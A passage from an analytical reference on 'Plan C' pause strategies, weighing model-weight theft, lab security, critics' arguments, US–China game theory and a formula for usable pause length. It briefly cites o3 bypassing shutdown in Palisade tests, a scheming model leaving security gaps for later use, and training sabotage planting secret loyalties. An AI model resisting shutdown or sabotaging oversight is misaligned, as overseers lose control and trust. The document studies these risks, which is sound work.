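Security work takes people away from other work. According to Zhang, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to defence after the two incidents. Its president, Greg Brockman, said an audit had found several serious problems that had since been fixed. Strict protection also slows the researchers who stay on capability work, because fewer of them can handle the weights and they need permission more often.

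Whether this uses up much of the lead depends on how long it takes. Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a short stop before a training run would use up little of it. But some security work takes much longer. *America's Superintelligence Project* predicts that securing AI supply chains, including chips and other hardware, would take years. A company with a lead of two to nine months cannot wait that long unless its rivals also wait. The report holds that this is no reason not to proceed.

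Methods are harder to protect than weights because they are so scattered, but in a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the problem manageable. They identify 44 kinds of attack and set out five levels of protection, each designed for a more capable attacker than the last. The measures at the lower levels are close to good industry practice, and most leading developers may already have them. The upper levels, which are the ones that matter against a state, therefore account for most of the lead time lost.

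Security can lengthen a lead too. If a rival advances mainly by copying, each leak the leader closes slows the rival down. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a case from Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap where American companies coordinate well but protect both weights and algorithms badly, and China progresses mostly through leaked models and methods. Slowing down early then has almost no downside, because China slows down too. The roadmap suggests that the companies might go only as fast as China would by itself, a policy it calls "China match". They could follow this policy until the handoff, or follow it as far as Min-H and pause there.

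This is the best support for Harjas's conclusion in the Plan C literature, but it holds only if American companies act together and China's own research is slow. If Chinese developers are making good progress by themselves, an American slowdown shrinks the lead even if nobody steals anything.

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap also covers the danger that an intruder, besides copying the model, might interfere with training to give it a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve the intruder. Under Plan C the company eventually hands its decisions to these systems, so one successful act of sabotage could undo everything the pause achieved. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest protecting training against even the most determined outsiders, and perhaps repeating parts of the computation to check that the company trained the model on the intended data. They also hope that methods for detecting scheming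 would reveal some secret loyalties.

### Models that find the flaws

AI may shorten the security work considerably. Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that models will make it much easier for defenders to find and fix long-standing flaws. OpenAI has started training its models to write more secure code than people can. It also hopes to use their mathematical skill for formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification. Until now this has been too laborious for most software. OpenAI calls the advantage to defenders meaningful but warns that it may be temporary.

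Attackers have similar tools, as Hacktron showed by getting into the forum's server. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the firm Abundant Security, told the Journal that until last year only a few thousand experts could find such flaws, and that AI agents are now giving less skilled people the same ability. But a leading AI company has one clear advantage over most targets, which is that it can run its newest model on its own systems for weeks before anyone outside has access to it.

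Using that model for defence is risky because a scheming model could leave a gap in the security systems to exploit later. The roadmap includes building and auditing these systems among the jobs for AI, but the *Distillation* calls this "scary from a control perspective". The company must either control the models that do this work or choose ones too weak to scheme.

It is difficult for a company to finish securing itself before it builds the model, because the models that would be best at securing it are close to those most worth stealing. A company that refuses to build them has to secure itself with weaker ones. If current models are good enough for that, it can still put security first. If they are not, it needs the stronger model's help to reach the level of security that building that model requires.

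The security a company needs also keeps changing. In early December 2026, Mowshowitz reported that US agencies and eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, were urging a rapid switch to new encryption after recent advances in breaking the old forms. A company that could have withstood a state's hackers in the autumn might not be able to now.

### Before the model or before the pause

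Harjas's rule is that nobody should build an automated researcher until its developer can protect the weights from theft by a state. Accepting this rule requires believing that a state could probably steal the weights, that the theft would remove most of the lead, that companies can become secure in a reasonable time using the models they have, and that other developers will not go ahead in the meantime. Some evidence suggests that a state could probably steal the weights. How much the theft would shorten the lead depends largely on the thief's computing power. At present, no law or agreement stops other developers from going ahead, so the assumption that they will wait is false.

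A weaker rule would let a company build the model but make its plan for a pause depend on how well it guards the weights. This rule makes sense as long as there is a substantial chance of theft and the company has some ability to reduce it beforehand, and recent incidents support both assumptions. But a company could misread the rule as permission to skip the pause whenever its security is bad. The most careless company would then keep building, which is worse than pausing when a rival may have stolen the model.

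To avoid this, the company has to check its security before it reaches Min-H, while it can still slow down. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, which also plans for a company called Magma, recommends preparing at this stage. Magma would scale up aggressively at first but have extreme security ready before AI speeds up its software research by more than about three times. A commenter on *The Checklist*, a list of what a company must do to succeed at AI safety, says that if AI develops quickly, the most important intervention is having extreme security in place when the acceleration becomes substantial.

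The commenter also objects to the standard *The Checklist* sets, which is protection against all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. That would stop a state's routine operations but not a top-priority one, and stealing a model that can automate AI research would surely be a top priority.

Even meeting the higher security standard would not persuade everyone that building the model is wise. *The Leopold Model*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues against pushing faster towards superintelligence and lists better security as only one of the things that would have to change first.

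Both rules also depend on a company judging its own security correctly. OpenAI learned of the weakness in its login system from three outsiders looking for a bounty.

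## The cases for scaling on, stopping earlier, or seeking an agreement

Under Plan C, one company develops AI almost to the point where it becomes dangerous, then stops, even if no one else does. Some critics object to stopping because a rival will use the time. Others object to building that far, and others doubt that any company can gain enough time without a deal between the United States and China. None of these critics focuses on stolen weights, but a theft would strengthen or weaken each of their arguments.

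### Keep scaling

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States as a whole should move fast. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect China to sign an AI treaty and then cheat, because American law would hold American companies to the treaty while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side ignored it. They add that China trails in models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains from anything that slows everyone else down.

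Dodge and Hochberg think inspections would be of little use, because AI is unlike a stock of missiles. The same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, after a conversation with one of them.) They also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other countries knew about and did nothing effective to stop. They conclude that the United States should deny its adversaries chips, tools and expertise, and that "going as quickly as possible" is the only plausible way for it to keep its technical superiority.

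Opponents of a treaty worry about losing ground and about one-sided enforcement. The worry about losing ground applies with more force to a company that pauses alone, because it gives up time without getting even a promise in return. The worry about enforcement does not apply, because the company can end its own pause on the day it sees a rival catching up, whereas a treaty might bind American companies for years.

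According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), Anthropic, itself an AI developer, warned in June that unilateral slowdowns could make the world less safe if less cautious developers carried on. But it asked for a way to slow or pause development if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage.

Amodei gives another reason to keep a lead. He thinks the example Anthropic sets, which other companies follow partly to compete for staff and customers, has more influence when Anthropic is ahead. On this view, a company that pauses loses some of its influence over how others build AI. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and unlike Dodge and Hochberg, he does not recommend going as fast as possible.

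*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a forecast by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), gives some support to the fear that an authoritarian state might win the race. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, and lists an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI as one of the two largest routes to that outcome. The figures rest largely on gut estimates and assume that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want.

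Without that last assumption, reaching superintelligence first may benefit nobody. Dodge and Hochberg cite a test from May 2025 in which Palisade Research told several models to allow a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 model bypassed the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs with that instruction and in 79 of 100 without it. They take such results as a reason to control the spread of advanced models, yet they recommend the fastest possible development. That advice makes sense if the danger of losing control is small compared with the danger of losing to China, but advocates of Plan C think it is large. They would add that a company with a real lead can pause for part of it and still be ahead when it resumes.

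### What a theft does to the case for speed

That last reply fails if the theft is hidden, because the company then resumes later than it should. Suppose the rival copied the model once, on the first day of a four-month pause, and makes half as much progress each month as the company could. When the pause ends, the company is two months' work behind, whereas it would have been two months ahead if it had kept scaling. In a case like this, Dodge and Hochberg are right that restraint gives the rival the advantage.

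The argument for speed is much weaker if the rival can steal the next model too. The lead is then never longer than the time the rival needs to copy each new version. If that takes two weeks, the leader is two weeks ahead, however fast it scales. Scaling faster gives a careless rival better models and leaves the leader less time to align each one before the rival takes it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the security needed to keep weights from foreign adversaries as unprecedented. A leader that has already lost one model without noticing has little reason to think the next one is safe.

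A theft strengthens the case for speed only if the thief cannot repeat it, and a leader unaware of the theft cannot tell whether the thief still has access. If the leader scales on because it fears it has lost its lead, it may strengthen the rival, which could steal the next model too.

Dodge and Hochberg's advice about hardware is less vulnerable to this problem. Chip controls limit how many copies of a model a rival can run, even if it stole the model. Dodge and Hochberg concede that the present controls leak. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking to use such chips through cloud services. They also cite estimates that the West's advantage in inputs such as chips has a half-life of five to ten years, and think it will be near ten only if the controls are properly enforced.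 Even five years is far longer than the pause in Plan C, so export controls could do a good deal to protect a pausing company, although Dodge and Hochberg recommend them as part of a race.

### Stop before the brink

Mowshowitz thinks the danger begins with the careful company's own model. In his reply to *Against SURA*, he argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to carry on. A company that continues then has the burden of proof, even if it plans to pause later.

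Mowshowitz grants what he considers Alexander's strongest point, which is that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that in many of the futures that go well, companies will have carried out something like Plan C competently. The two disagree about whether calls to stop unilaterally make Plan C less likely to succeed. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues that people who make such calls give up chances of executing Plan C for a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause, or for none. Mowshowitz thinks extreme calls could do harm but expects reasonable ones to help even Plan C, although he says the direction of the effect is unclear.

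As Mowshowitz summarises the essay, Alexander thinks stopping unilaterally makes sense only on some combination of four assumptions: that alignment is close to hopeless, at least under Plan C; that racing is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that people who quit help bring about a pause by raising awareness. Mowshowitz replies that the list is incomplete, so stopping could be right even if all four were false. He is very unsure about the first, writing that alignment under Plan C might be hopeless or might be difficult but quite doable.

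Vitalik Buterin focuses more on what companies would do before the pause. Plan C's first step, and the only one under way now, is a race to widen the lead. Buterin compares the plan with openly nationalist calls to accelerate and concludes that the two differ greatly in tone but are basically the same. In both, people who consider themselves the good side build dangerous AI quickly to have it first.

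Plan C's supporters can rightly say that their company is different because it intends to stop. But outsiders can't check that intention until the race is nearly over, when the company will have the most to lose by stopping. Whether or not it later pauses, the company also speeds up the race, which is the harm Buterin objects to.

Buterin also thinks Plan C violates a principle from Alexander's own earlier essays. There Alexander recommended "asymmetric weapons", methods such as reasoned debate that work better for people who are right, over methods such as violence that work equally well for anyone. A rival that sincerely considers itself the responsible party has the same reason to race, and the two developers cannot both be ahead. Alexander's version allows several careful companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts. That would help where the companies trust one another,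 but it does little for a Chinese and an American developer that each think the other is reckless.

A hidden theft adds a practical problem to Buterin's moral one. If a careless rival copies the careful company's model on the first day of the pause, the race will have brought that rival close to dangerous AI sooner than it could have got there alone.

In a reply to Buterin that Pace quotes, Alexander says he also favours bargains that benefit both sides, and accepts that the careful companies may fail to agree on a pause. But if a bargain fails, he does not think people should press the better side to surrender. He compares such pressure to asking good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

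Pace answers with other analogies. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens raises its own militia to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. In another, firing more than a hundred nuclear weapons would make humanity extinct, and a country builds a stockpile so it can threaten everyone before a worse country does. Pace wants readers to conclude that the authorities should stop both.

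Which analogies fit depends on how dangerous the careful company's own model is. A mistake by Ukraine's commanders would not make their army kill everyone, but a mistake by the company could have that result if its model is dangerous enough. Alexander's comparison is reasonable if the careful company's model is much safer than its rival's, while Pace's is closer if either model could easily escape control. A theft makes the two models more alike, since the rival starts with the same weights and flaws. The careful company is then safer only to the extent that it uses better safeguards and learns from its pause.

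### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Irving argues that Alexander's objections apply to a weak version of the unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a leading company announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and possibly smaller capabilities research as well. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If others do not follow, it resumes training.

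The company would define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It would also say that it wants to work with other companies and governments to strengthen the definition over time. Irving doubts that getting companies to promise to pause if others do would be simpler. Those companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their competitors will do, which companies seldom do. His own plan has a milder form of this problem, because the company still has to judge whether anyone has followed its example.

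Stopping early also has a drawback. In a forum comment, Tom Davidson guesses that a pause could be ten times more useful once AI is capable enough to work on the problems the pause is meant to solve. Davidson would therefore choose an international pause in two years over one now. This is a good argument against spending the whole lead early, but Irving's pause need not use all of it. If no competitor responds, the company can resume with much of its lead intact and still carry out Plan C later.

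The condition for resuming works reasonably well with visible competitors, which publish models, hire staff and buy chips. For a rival that nobody can see, the result depends on how the company words the condition:

- If it will resume when it learns that others are continuing, a hidden rival never triggers the condition. The company may stay paused while the rival improves the stolen model.
- If it will resume unless it can confirm that everyone has stopped, it will always resume, because it can never rule out a secret project. Its pause would then end even if every known competitor had joined.

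A fixed end date would avoid both problems. The company would resume on that date unless it had a reason to extend the pause, such as a competitor joining or new evidence about what its rivals could do. The date would limit how much a hidden rival could gain, but if the company made it public, a thief would know how long the pause was due to last.

A theft would also undermine Irving's pause less, because the pause comes earlier, when the model a thief could take is weaker. This gives a company that doubts its security a reason to try pausing early, even if few competitors seem likely to follow.

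### A verified agreement

*AI 2040* proposes that governments agree on a slowdown, and calls this the AI Futures Project's least bad known plan. Plan C is better than an open race by the risk estimates of Greenblatt, one of the paper's authors, but the group has two main reasons for not relying on it.

Lifland's group thinks a company's lead is far too short. In the group's response to Amodei, Lifland writes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. The group does not believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up their work. If that is right, a four-month pause can improve the odds that the next step is safe but cannot ensure it.

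The AI Futures Project also worries that if the leading company succeeds in aligning its systems, a tiny group, or even one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. The systems would give their controllers various options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. The Project accepts that choosing the lesser evil is generally right, but it will not advocate a plan that it thinks has such a high chance of ending in extinction or dictatorship.

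nonplus is less worried about company leaders, and gives the routes that involve only them a combined chance of about 8%, mainly because a government could see a company becoming too powerful and stop it. But the other of the two largest routes in that forecast is a democratic head of government working with a leading AI company. A pause that produced well-aligned AI would do nothing to prevent this, and might make it easier, since the AI would obey.

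War is another danger. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, observes that a state might join an agreement even if it doubted that AI could escape control, because it feared that another state would use AI to seek military supremacy or that someone would start a war to prevent this. A company racing towards superintelligence under Plan C could provoke that fear in other governments, and stopping privately for a few months would not be enough to remove it.

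Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses "capability restraint" to mean slowing or steering AI development for safety. One actor can restrain itself by spending a lead or by dropping out of the race. But spending a lead gives it no more time than the length of the lead, and if it drops out, the remaining developers still pose the danger. Carlsmith therefore thinks collective restraint is worth serious effort, and tries to show that the incentives for it are better than people assume.

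### Why two rivals might both hold back

An arms race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that AI may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) goes further and argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

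In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To compare these outcomes, we can assign a value of 1 to a surviving world led by your country, 0.5 to one led by the rival, 0.75 (midway between them) to one where neither side rushed, and 0 to extinction.

Mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68. Rushing while the rival holds back is worth only 0.5, because everyone dies half the time. But if the rival rushes and wins while your country waits, the result is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. So each country should hold back if it expects the other to, and rush otherwise.

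A country may face a rival that is secretly rushing and would win unless the country rushed too. On the same figures, restraint is still the better choice as long as the chance of this is below about 37%. The limit falls to about 14% for a country that values a rival-led world at only 0.25. An agreement may therefore be worth having even without proof that no secret project exists, though these numbers are only illustrations.

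Carlsmith warns that the reasoning fails if one side does not believe in the danger, since that side will rush regardless of what others do. A rival that steals a powerful model and runs it without safeguards may well not believe in the danger. Discovering a theft would therefore suggest that the rival is less worried about the danger as well as more capable, and might make the other side unwilling to hold back.

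Carlsmith also considers how long a slowdown would be worthwhile if everyone really complied. People die while they wait for the benefits of superintelligence, and the world remains exposed to other catastrophes. He puts the first risk at about 0.75% a year for the average person and the second at 0.1% a year for humanity. On these figures, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between a tenth of a percentage point and a full point. He thinks a reduction of that size would be easy to achieve for at least the first few years. The delay in Plan C lasts only months, well within that period, so the harm from waiting is a poor argument against it, and what a rival does in the meantime matters much more.

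### What inspectors could and could not see

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. Inspectors would concentrate on compute. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and the data centres that use these chips are large and use a lot of power. Proposals include chips that report their location, meters that record how much an AI system runs, and technical proof of what a training run involved.

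Research on better methods is harder to detect. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might well be slower during a pause, or faster if AI did the research. Carlsmith mentions the Soviet Union's huge biological weapons programme as a precedent for undetected work, since it continued for years under a treaty that lacked effective verification.

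A project with stolen weights would not need those two or four years, because it would match the paused leader on the first day. It would also skip the large training run, which compute monitoring is best suited to catch. Dodge and Hochberg's objection to inspections is strongest in this case. Inspectors at a declared data centre would see servers running an AI model, as they expected, and would have no obvious sign of a theft unless they could compare the model with the leader's or trace its origin.

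Verification would probably not reveal the theft of a model, but it would have a better chance of detecting what the rival did next. To turn the copy into a more capable model, the rival would need chips for experiments, for running many copies at once, and eventually for a large training run of its own. An agreement that metered such work in declared data centres would force the rival to use hidden ones, where it would have far less compute. This could make the stolen model much less useful.

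An agreement could also create new leaks. Carlsmith hopes that developers would be able to continue once they had shown that the next step was safe, which would require an international body to examine their evidence. A neutral regulator can do this within one country without passing secrets to competitors, but rival governments would each suspect that some of the international body's staff worked for the other side. Any methods those staff leaked would help secret projects catch up, including any that already had the weights.

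*AI 2040* avoids this problem by having companies publish all their AI research and letting dozens of them reach the frontier. This gives up the secrecy that Plan C depends on, but a theft does less damage because safety no longer depends on one company's lead. The plan instead needs governments to keep hidden compute small and to act when they find some. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response, objects that the plan contains no actual decision procedures. That gap would matter if inspectors found an undeclared data centre and the parties disagreed about whether it broke the deal.

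In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes a supplement that needs no inspectors. Governments would publicly agree that anyone who broke a deal should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligence would then know how people wanted it to treat whoever had cheated to build it. This might deter a thief who expected the system to respect such agreements, but it would not deter one who expected the system to obey its owner. A misaligned system might also ignore the agreement.

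Negotiations would take time and might fail. Lifland recommends that American developers pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that they are serious, while the government seeks an agreement. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so the two countries have at least begun to cooperate. If China seems determined to race regardless, Lifland would have American developers resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China" while their government tries to slow China down. The developers would then need to know how fast China could go, and an estimate based on China's own models would be too low if China were secretly running an American one.

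## How much head start is left when the rival runs the same weights

A rival that steals the leader's best model catches up at once but still has to build the next one. The leader can then pause only for as long as the extra time the thief would need to build it. A thief with few chips may need years for work the leader could do in months, while one with nearly as many chips as the leader may need only a few weeks more.

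### A simple model of the usable pause

The formula below is this reference's own simple model and does not come from the Plan C literature. It has three inputs:

- G is the number of months the rival would need to match the leader's current model without stealing it.
- D is the number of months of full-speed work the leader needs to get from that model to the next decisive capability level, for instance superintelligence.
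- s is the rival's speed as a fraction of the leader's, so a rival with s = 0.5 makes half as much progress each month.

Suppose the leader pauses for P months and then works at full speed. It reaches the next level after P + D months. The rival takes G months to match the current model and D/s months for the rest, so it arrives after G + D/s months. The leader arrives first if P + D is smaller than G + D/s, which means that the pause has to be shorter than

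G + D(1/s − 1).

A rival that copies the weights on the first day of the pause skips the G months, and the usable pause falls to

D(1/s − 1).

The theft therefore costs the leader exactly G months. Any pause it can still afford comes from its greater speed.

Suppose the next level is six months away (D = 6) and the rival would have needed six months to catch up (G = 6). If the rival works at half the leader's speed, the usable pause is 12 months without a theft and 6 months with one. If it works at 0.8 of the leader's speed, the pause is 7.5 months without a theft and 1.5 months with one. If the two are equally fast, the leader can pause for at most six months without a theft and not at all after one.

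A leader that is no faster than its rival can never pause for longer than its lead and still reach the next level first. A faster leader can, because it can overtake a rival that got ahead during the pause. In the earlier example of a four-month pause and a thief half as fast, the leader resumes two months' work behind but catches up four months later. If the next level is six months away, the leader still gets there first. Few boards would be comfortable falling behind in this way, and the formula leaves out any harm the rival's models might do while they are ahead.

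A later theft also lengthens the usable pause. Each month of delay from better security adds a month, as does each month the thief spends getting the model to run well on its own machines, up to a total of G months.

The model is crude in other ways. It assumes that both speeds are constant, that a single threshold decides everything, and that the leader stops all capability work. A company that only postpones a training run, as Anthropic did in November, loses less of its lead. The result is also an upper limit and includes no margin for error.

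### The months a theft would remove

Chinese models give the best available idea of G, since China is the rival in most of these plans. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then. It compared 35 models on 16 benchmarks and estimated that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own published results suggested about two months. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public, which makes its estimate more believable.

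*How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, with closed ones. The open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or not, so the gap on private benchmarks is probably more accurate.

The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It puts the gap for the best open models since January 2026 at four months.

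The gap in hacking ability between open and closed models narrowed for a while. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on short tasks. In a 32-step simulated break-in to a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. But AI research also consists of long tasks, so the larger gap may be more relevant. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch's own measure of hacking ability.

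A reasonable range for G is therefore about four to eight months, well within the one to twelve months that Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap assumes for Plan C. If a company relied only on such a lead, a theft would eliminate all of it.

The true G could be longer than the measured gap for two reasons. These tests compare released models, and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones, though a Chinese company might be holding something back as well. G is also meant to be the time the rival would need without help, while the measured gap already reflects whatever Chinese developers gained by distilling American models.

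### How much compute the thief would have

We can estimate the rival's research speed from its computing power. Let c be the rival's compute and s its speed, both as fractions of the leader's, with s = c^a. The exponent a measures how strongly speed depends on compute. If a is 0, compute makes no difference, and if a is 1, a rival with a tenth of the compute goes a tenth as fast. With c = 0.1 and D = 6, exponents of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 leave the leader a head start of about 6, 13 and 24 months, respectively, after a theft.

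National figures suggest a compute ratio close to a tenth. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China therefore has about a seventh as much as the United States.

But the leader in Plan C is one company, with only part of America's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit for such counts. OpenAI needed about half of that to serve its users, which left about 870,000 for research and training.

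China had about two million AI chips at the time, judging from Epoch's estimate that 660,000 smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of the total. If the government had taken a quarter of them for one project, it would have had 500,000, or 57% of OpenAI's research compute. On that comparison, a thief would have been a close competitor. The estimate of smuggled chips is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

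The table gives the usable pause after a theft for several values of c, again with D = 6.

| Rival's compute relative to the leader's | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 (a quarter of China's chips against OpenAI's research compute, end of 2025) | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
| 0.35 (SpaceX's AI division against OpenAI, all compute, end of 2025) | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
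| 0.1 | 6 months | 13 months | 24 months |
| 0.03 (a hidden project with a thirtieth of the leader's compute) | 11 months | 27 months | 59 months |

SpaceX's AI division serves only as an example of size. Epoch ranks it fifth among the large American developers, so the race would be closer than the second row shows if one of the other three were the thief's victim instead of OpenAI, or were the careless rival.

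How much time the leader still has for alignment research after a theft therefore depends more on whether the thief can concentrate its chips than on how many its country owns. This is partly a political matter, because China's chips are spread over many companies that need them for their own customers, and a government that requisitioned a quarter of them would have trouble hiding it. A single company that bought the stolen weights might have far fewer than 500,000 chips.

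The American leader's advantage in compute grows over time, at least while export controls hold. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Epoch's *AI chips* reports that the new computing capacity sold worldwide is doubling every nine months, so a rival that stole the weights but cannot buy more chips falls behind quickly, even if it keeps all the chips it has.

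A change in US policy could undo much of this. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the sale would also more than double the computing power China had at the end of 2025.

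### How strongly research depends on compute

A thief that has the stolen model do its research must divide its chips between running copies of the model and testing their ideas.

How far more researchers can make up for fewer experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress however much there is of the other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using changes in each company's mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024 as salaries rose and computing got cheaper.

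Two ways of measuring compute gave opposite answers. When compute was counted directly, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was 2.58, which means they replace each other easily. When it was counted as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model used, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

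Neither answer is well supported. The data contain only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most of those years, so they assumed research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They point out that this assumption matters most for the second answer, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

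The dispute matters less, however, for a rival that has stolen the model. Suppose AI models do virtually all the research, and the rival has a tenth of the leader's compute. It can run a tenth as many copies of the model and a tenth as many experiments. Because both inputs shrink in the same proportion, the rival's research effort in Whitfill and Wu's equations is a tenth of the leader's, regardless of how well one input replaces the other (the elasticity).

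Its speed would fall by less than that. Ten teams working side by side make less than ten times the progress of one, because they duplicate work and have to wait for each other's results. Whitfill and Wu's equation accounts for this with an exponent of at most 1. In the fully automated case that exponent is *a*, which they did not estimate.

The exponent a should be lower before AI does the research, since a rival with few chips can still have good staff. A forum post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, puts compute's share in research output at about two-thirds and people's at one-third. If the exponent for parallel work is 0.75, a would be 0.5 while people do the research and 0.75 once AI does. For a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute and D = 6, the usable pause would then rise from 13 months to about 28, because research would depend more on chips and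 less on staff.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) offer some further support for a high exponent. They study the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, which has grown exponentially since 2019, as has compute. In their model, better methods come from spending more compute on research, so the growth in task length has to be proportional to the growth in compute. A thief with a fixed stock of chips would then slow down a lot. But the model assumes that AI can't speed up its own development without more hardware, and Min-H is the level at which such a speedup becomes a serious possibility.

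A thief might lack more than compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data and three kinds of compute (for experiments, for running models and for training) as possible bottlenecks. Stolen weights ease the shortage of skilled labour but do little about the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only when AI can replace human thinking and leaves out experiments and training, so it can't show how much a shortage of chips would slow a thief down.

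### How short the next step could be

Faster research helps the leader less than one might expect, because the usable pause after a theft is proportional to D. A leader that works three times as fast as the thief gains two months on it for every month it works, but it has little time to gain anything if the next level is only a month away. With D = 1, c = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the usable pause is about 2 months instead of 13.

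Whether D will be that short depends on whether a lack of experiments slows automated research. Epoch AI argued that it would, and that a self-accelerating burst of progress would soon end. Its main evidence came from American manufacturing, where labour and machinery are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) translates such figures into a speed limit. If AI research were like manufacturing, it could go about six times as fast as it does now, no matter how many brilliant AI researchers joined in. Other estimates from the wider economy imply limits of between 2 and 100 times. Forethought, a research organisation, finds a limit below 10 implausible, for several reasons:

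- AI researchers could learn from smaller experiments, design them better and stop the hopeless ones early, and a washing-machine factory has no equivalent to any of this.
- As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments.
- Large experiments have already become scarcer, since training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute, and progress did not slow down over the past ten years.
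- The economic estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to machinery changed by a factor of about two, and AI could change it by factors of thousands.

The third reason is the best because it is about AI rather than factories. It also casts doubt on Whitfill and Wu's second answer, in which large experiments are the input that matters. Even so, Forethought gives only a 10–40% chance that AI training becomes at least 100,000 times as efficient within a year without new hardware.

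D can be short without anything so dramatic. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that automated research fits more than three years of progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it fits in more than ten. At three times the present pace, a level that now looks six months away would be two months away, and the leader in the theft example could pause for about four months. At ten times the pace, the leader could pause for less than six weeks. Even under the sixfold limit from manufacturing, D could fall from six months to one.

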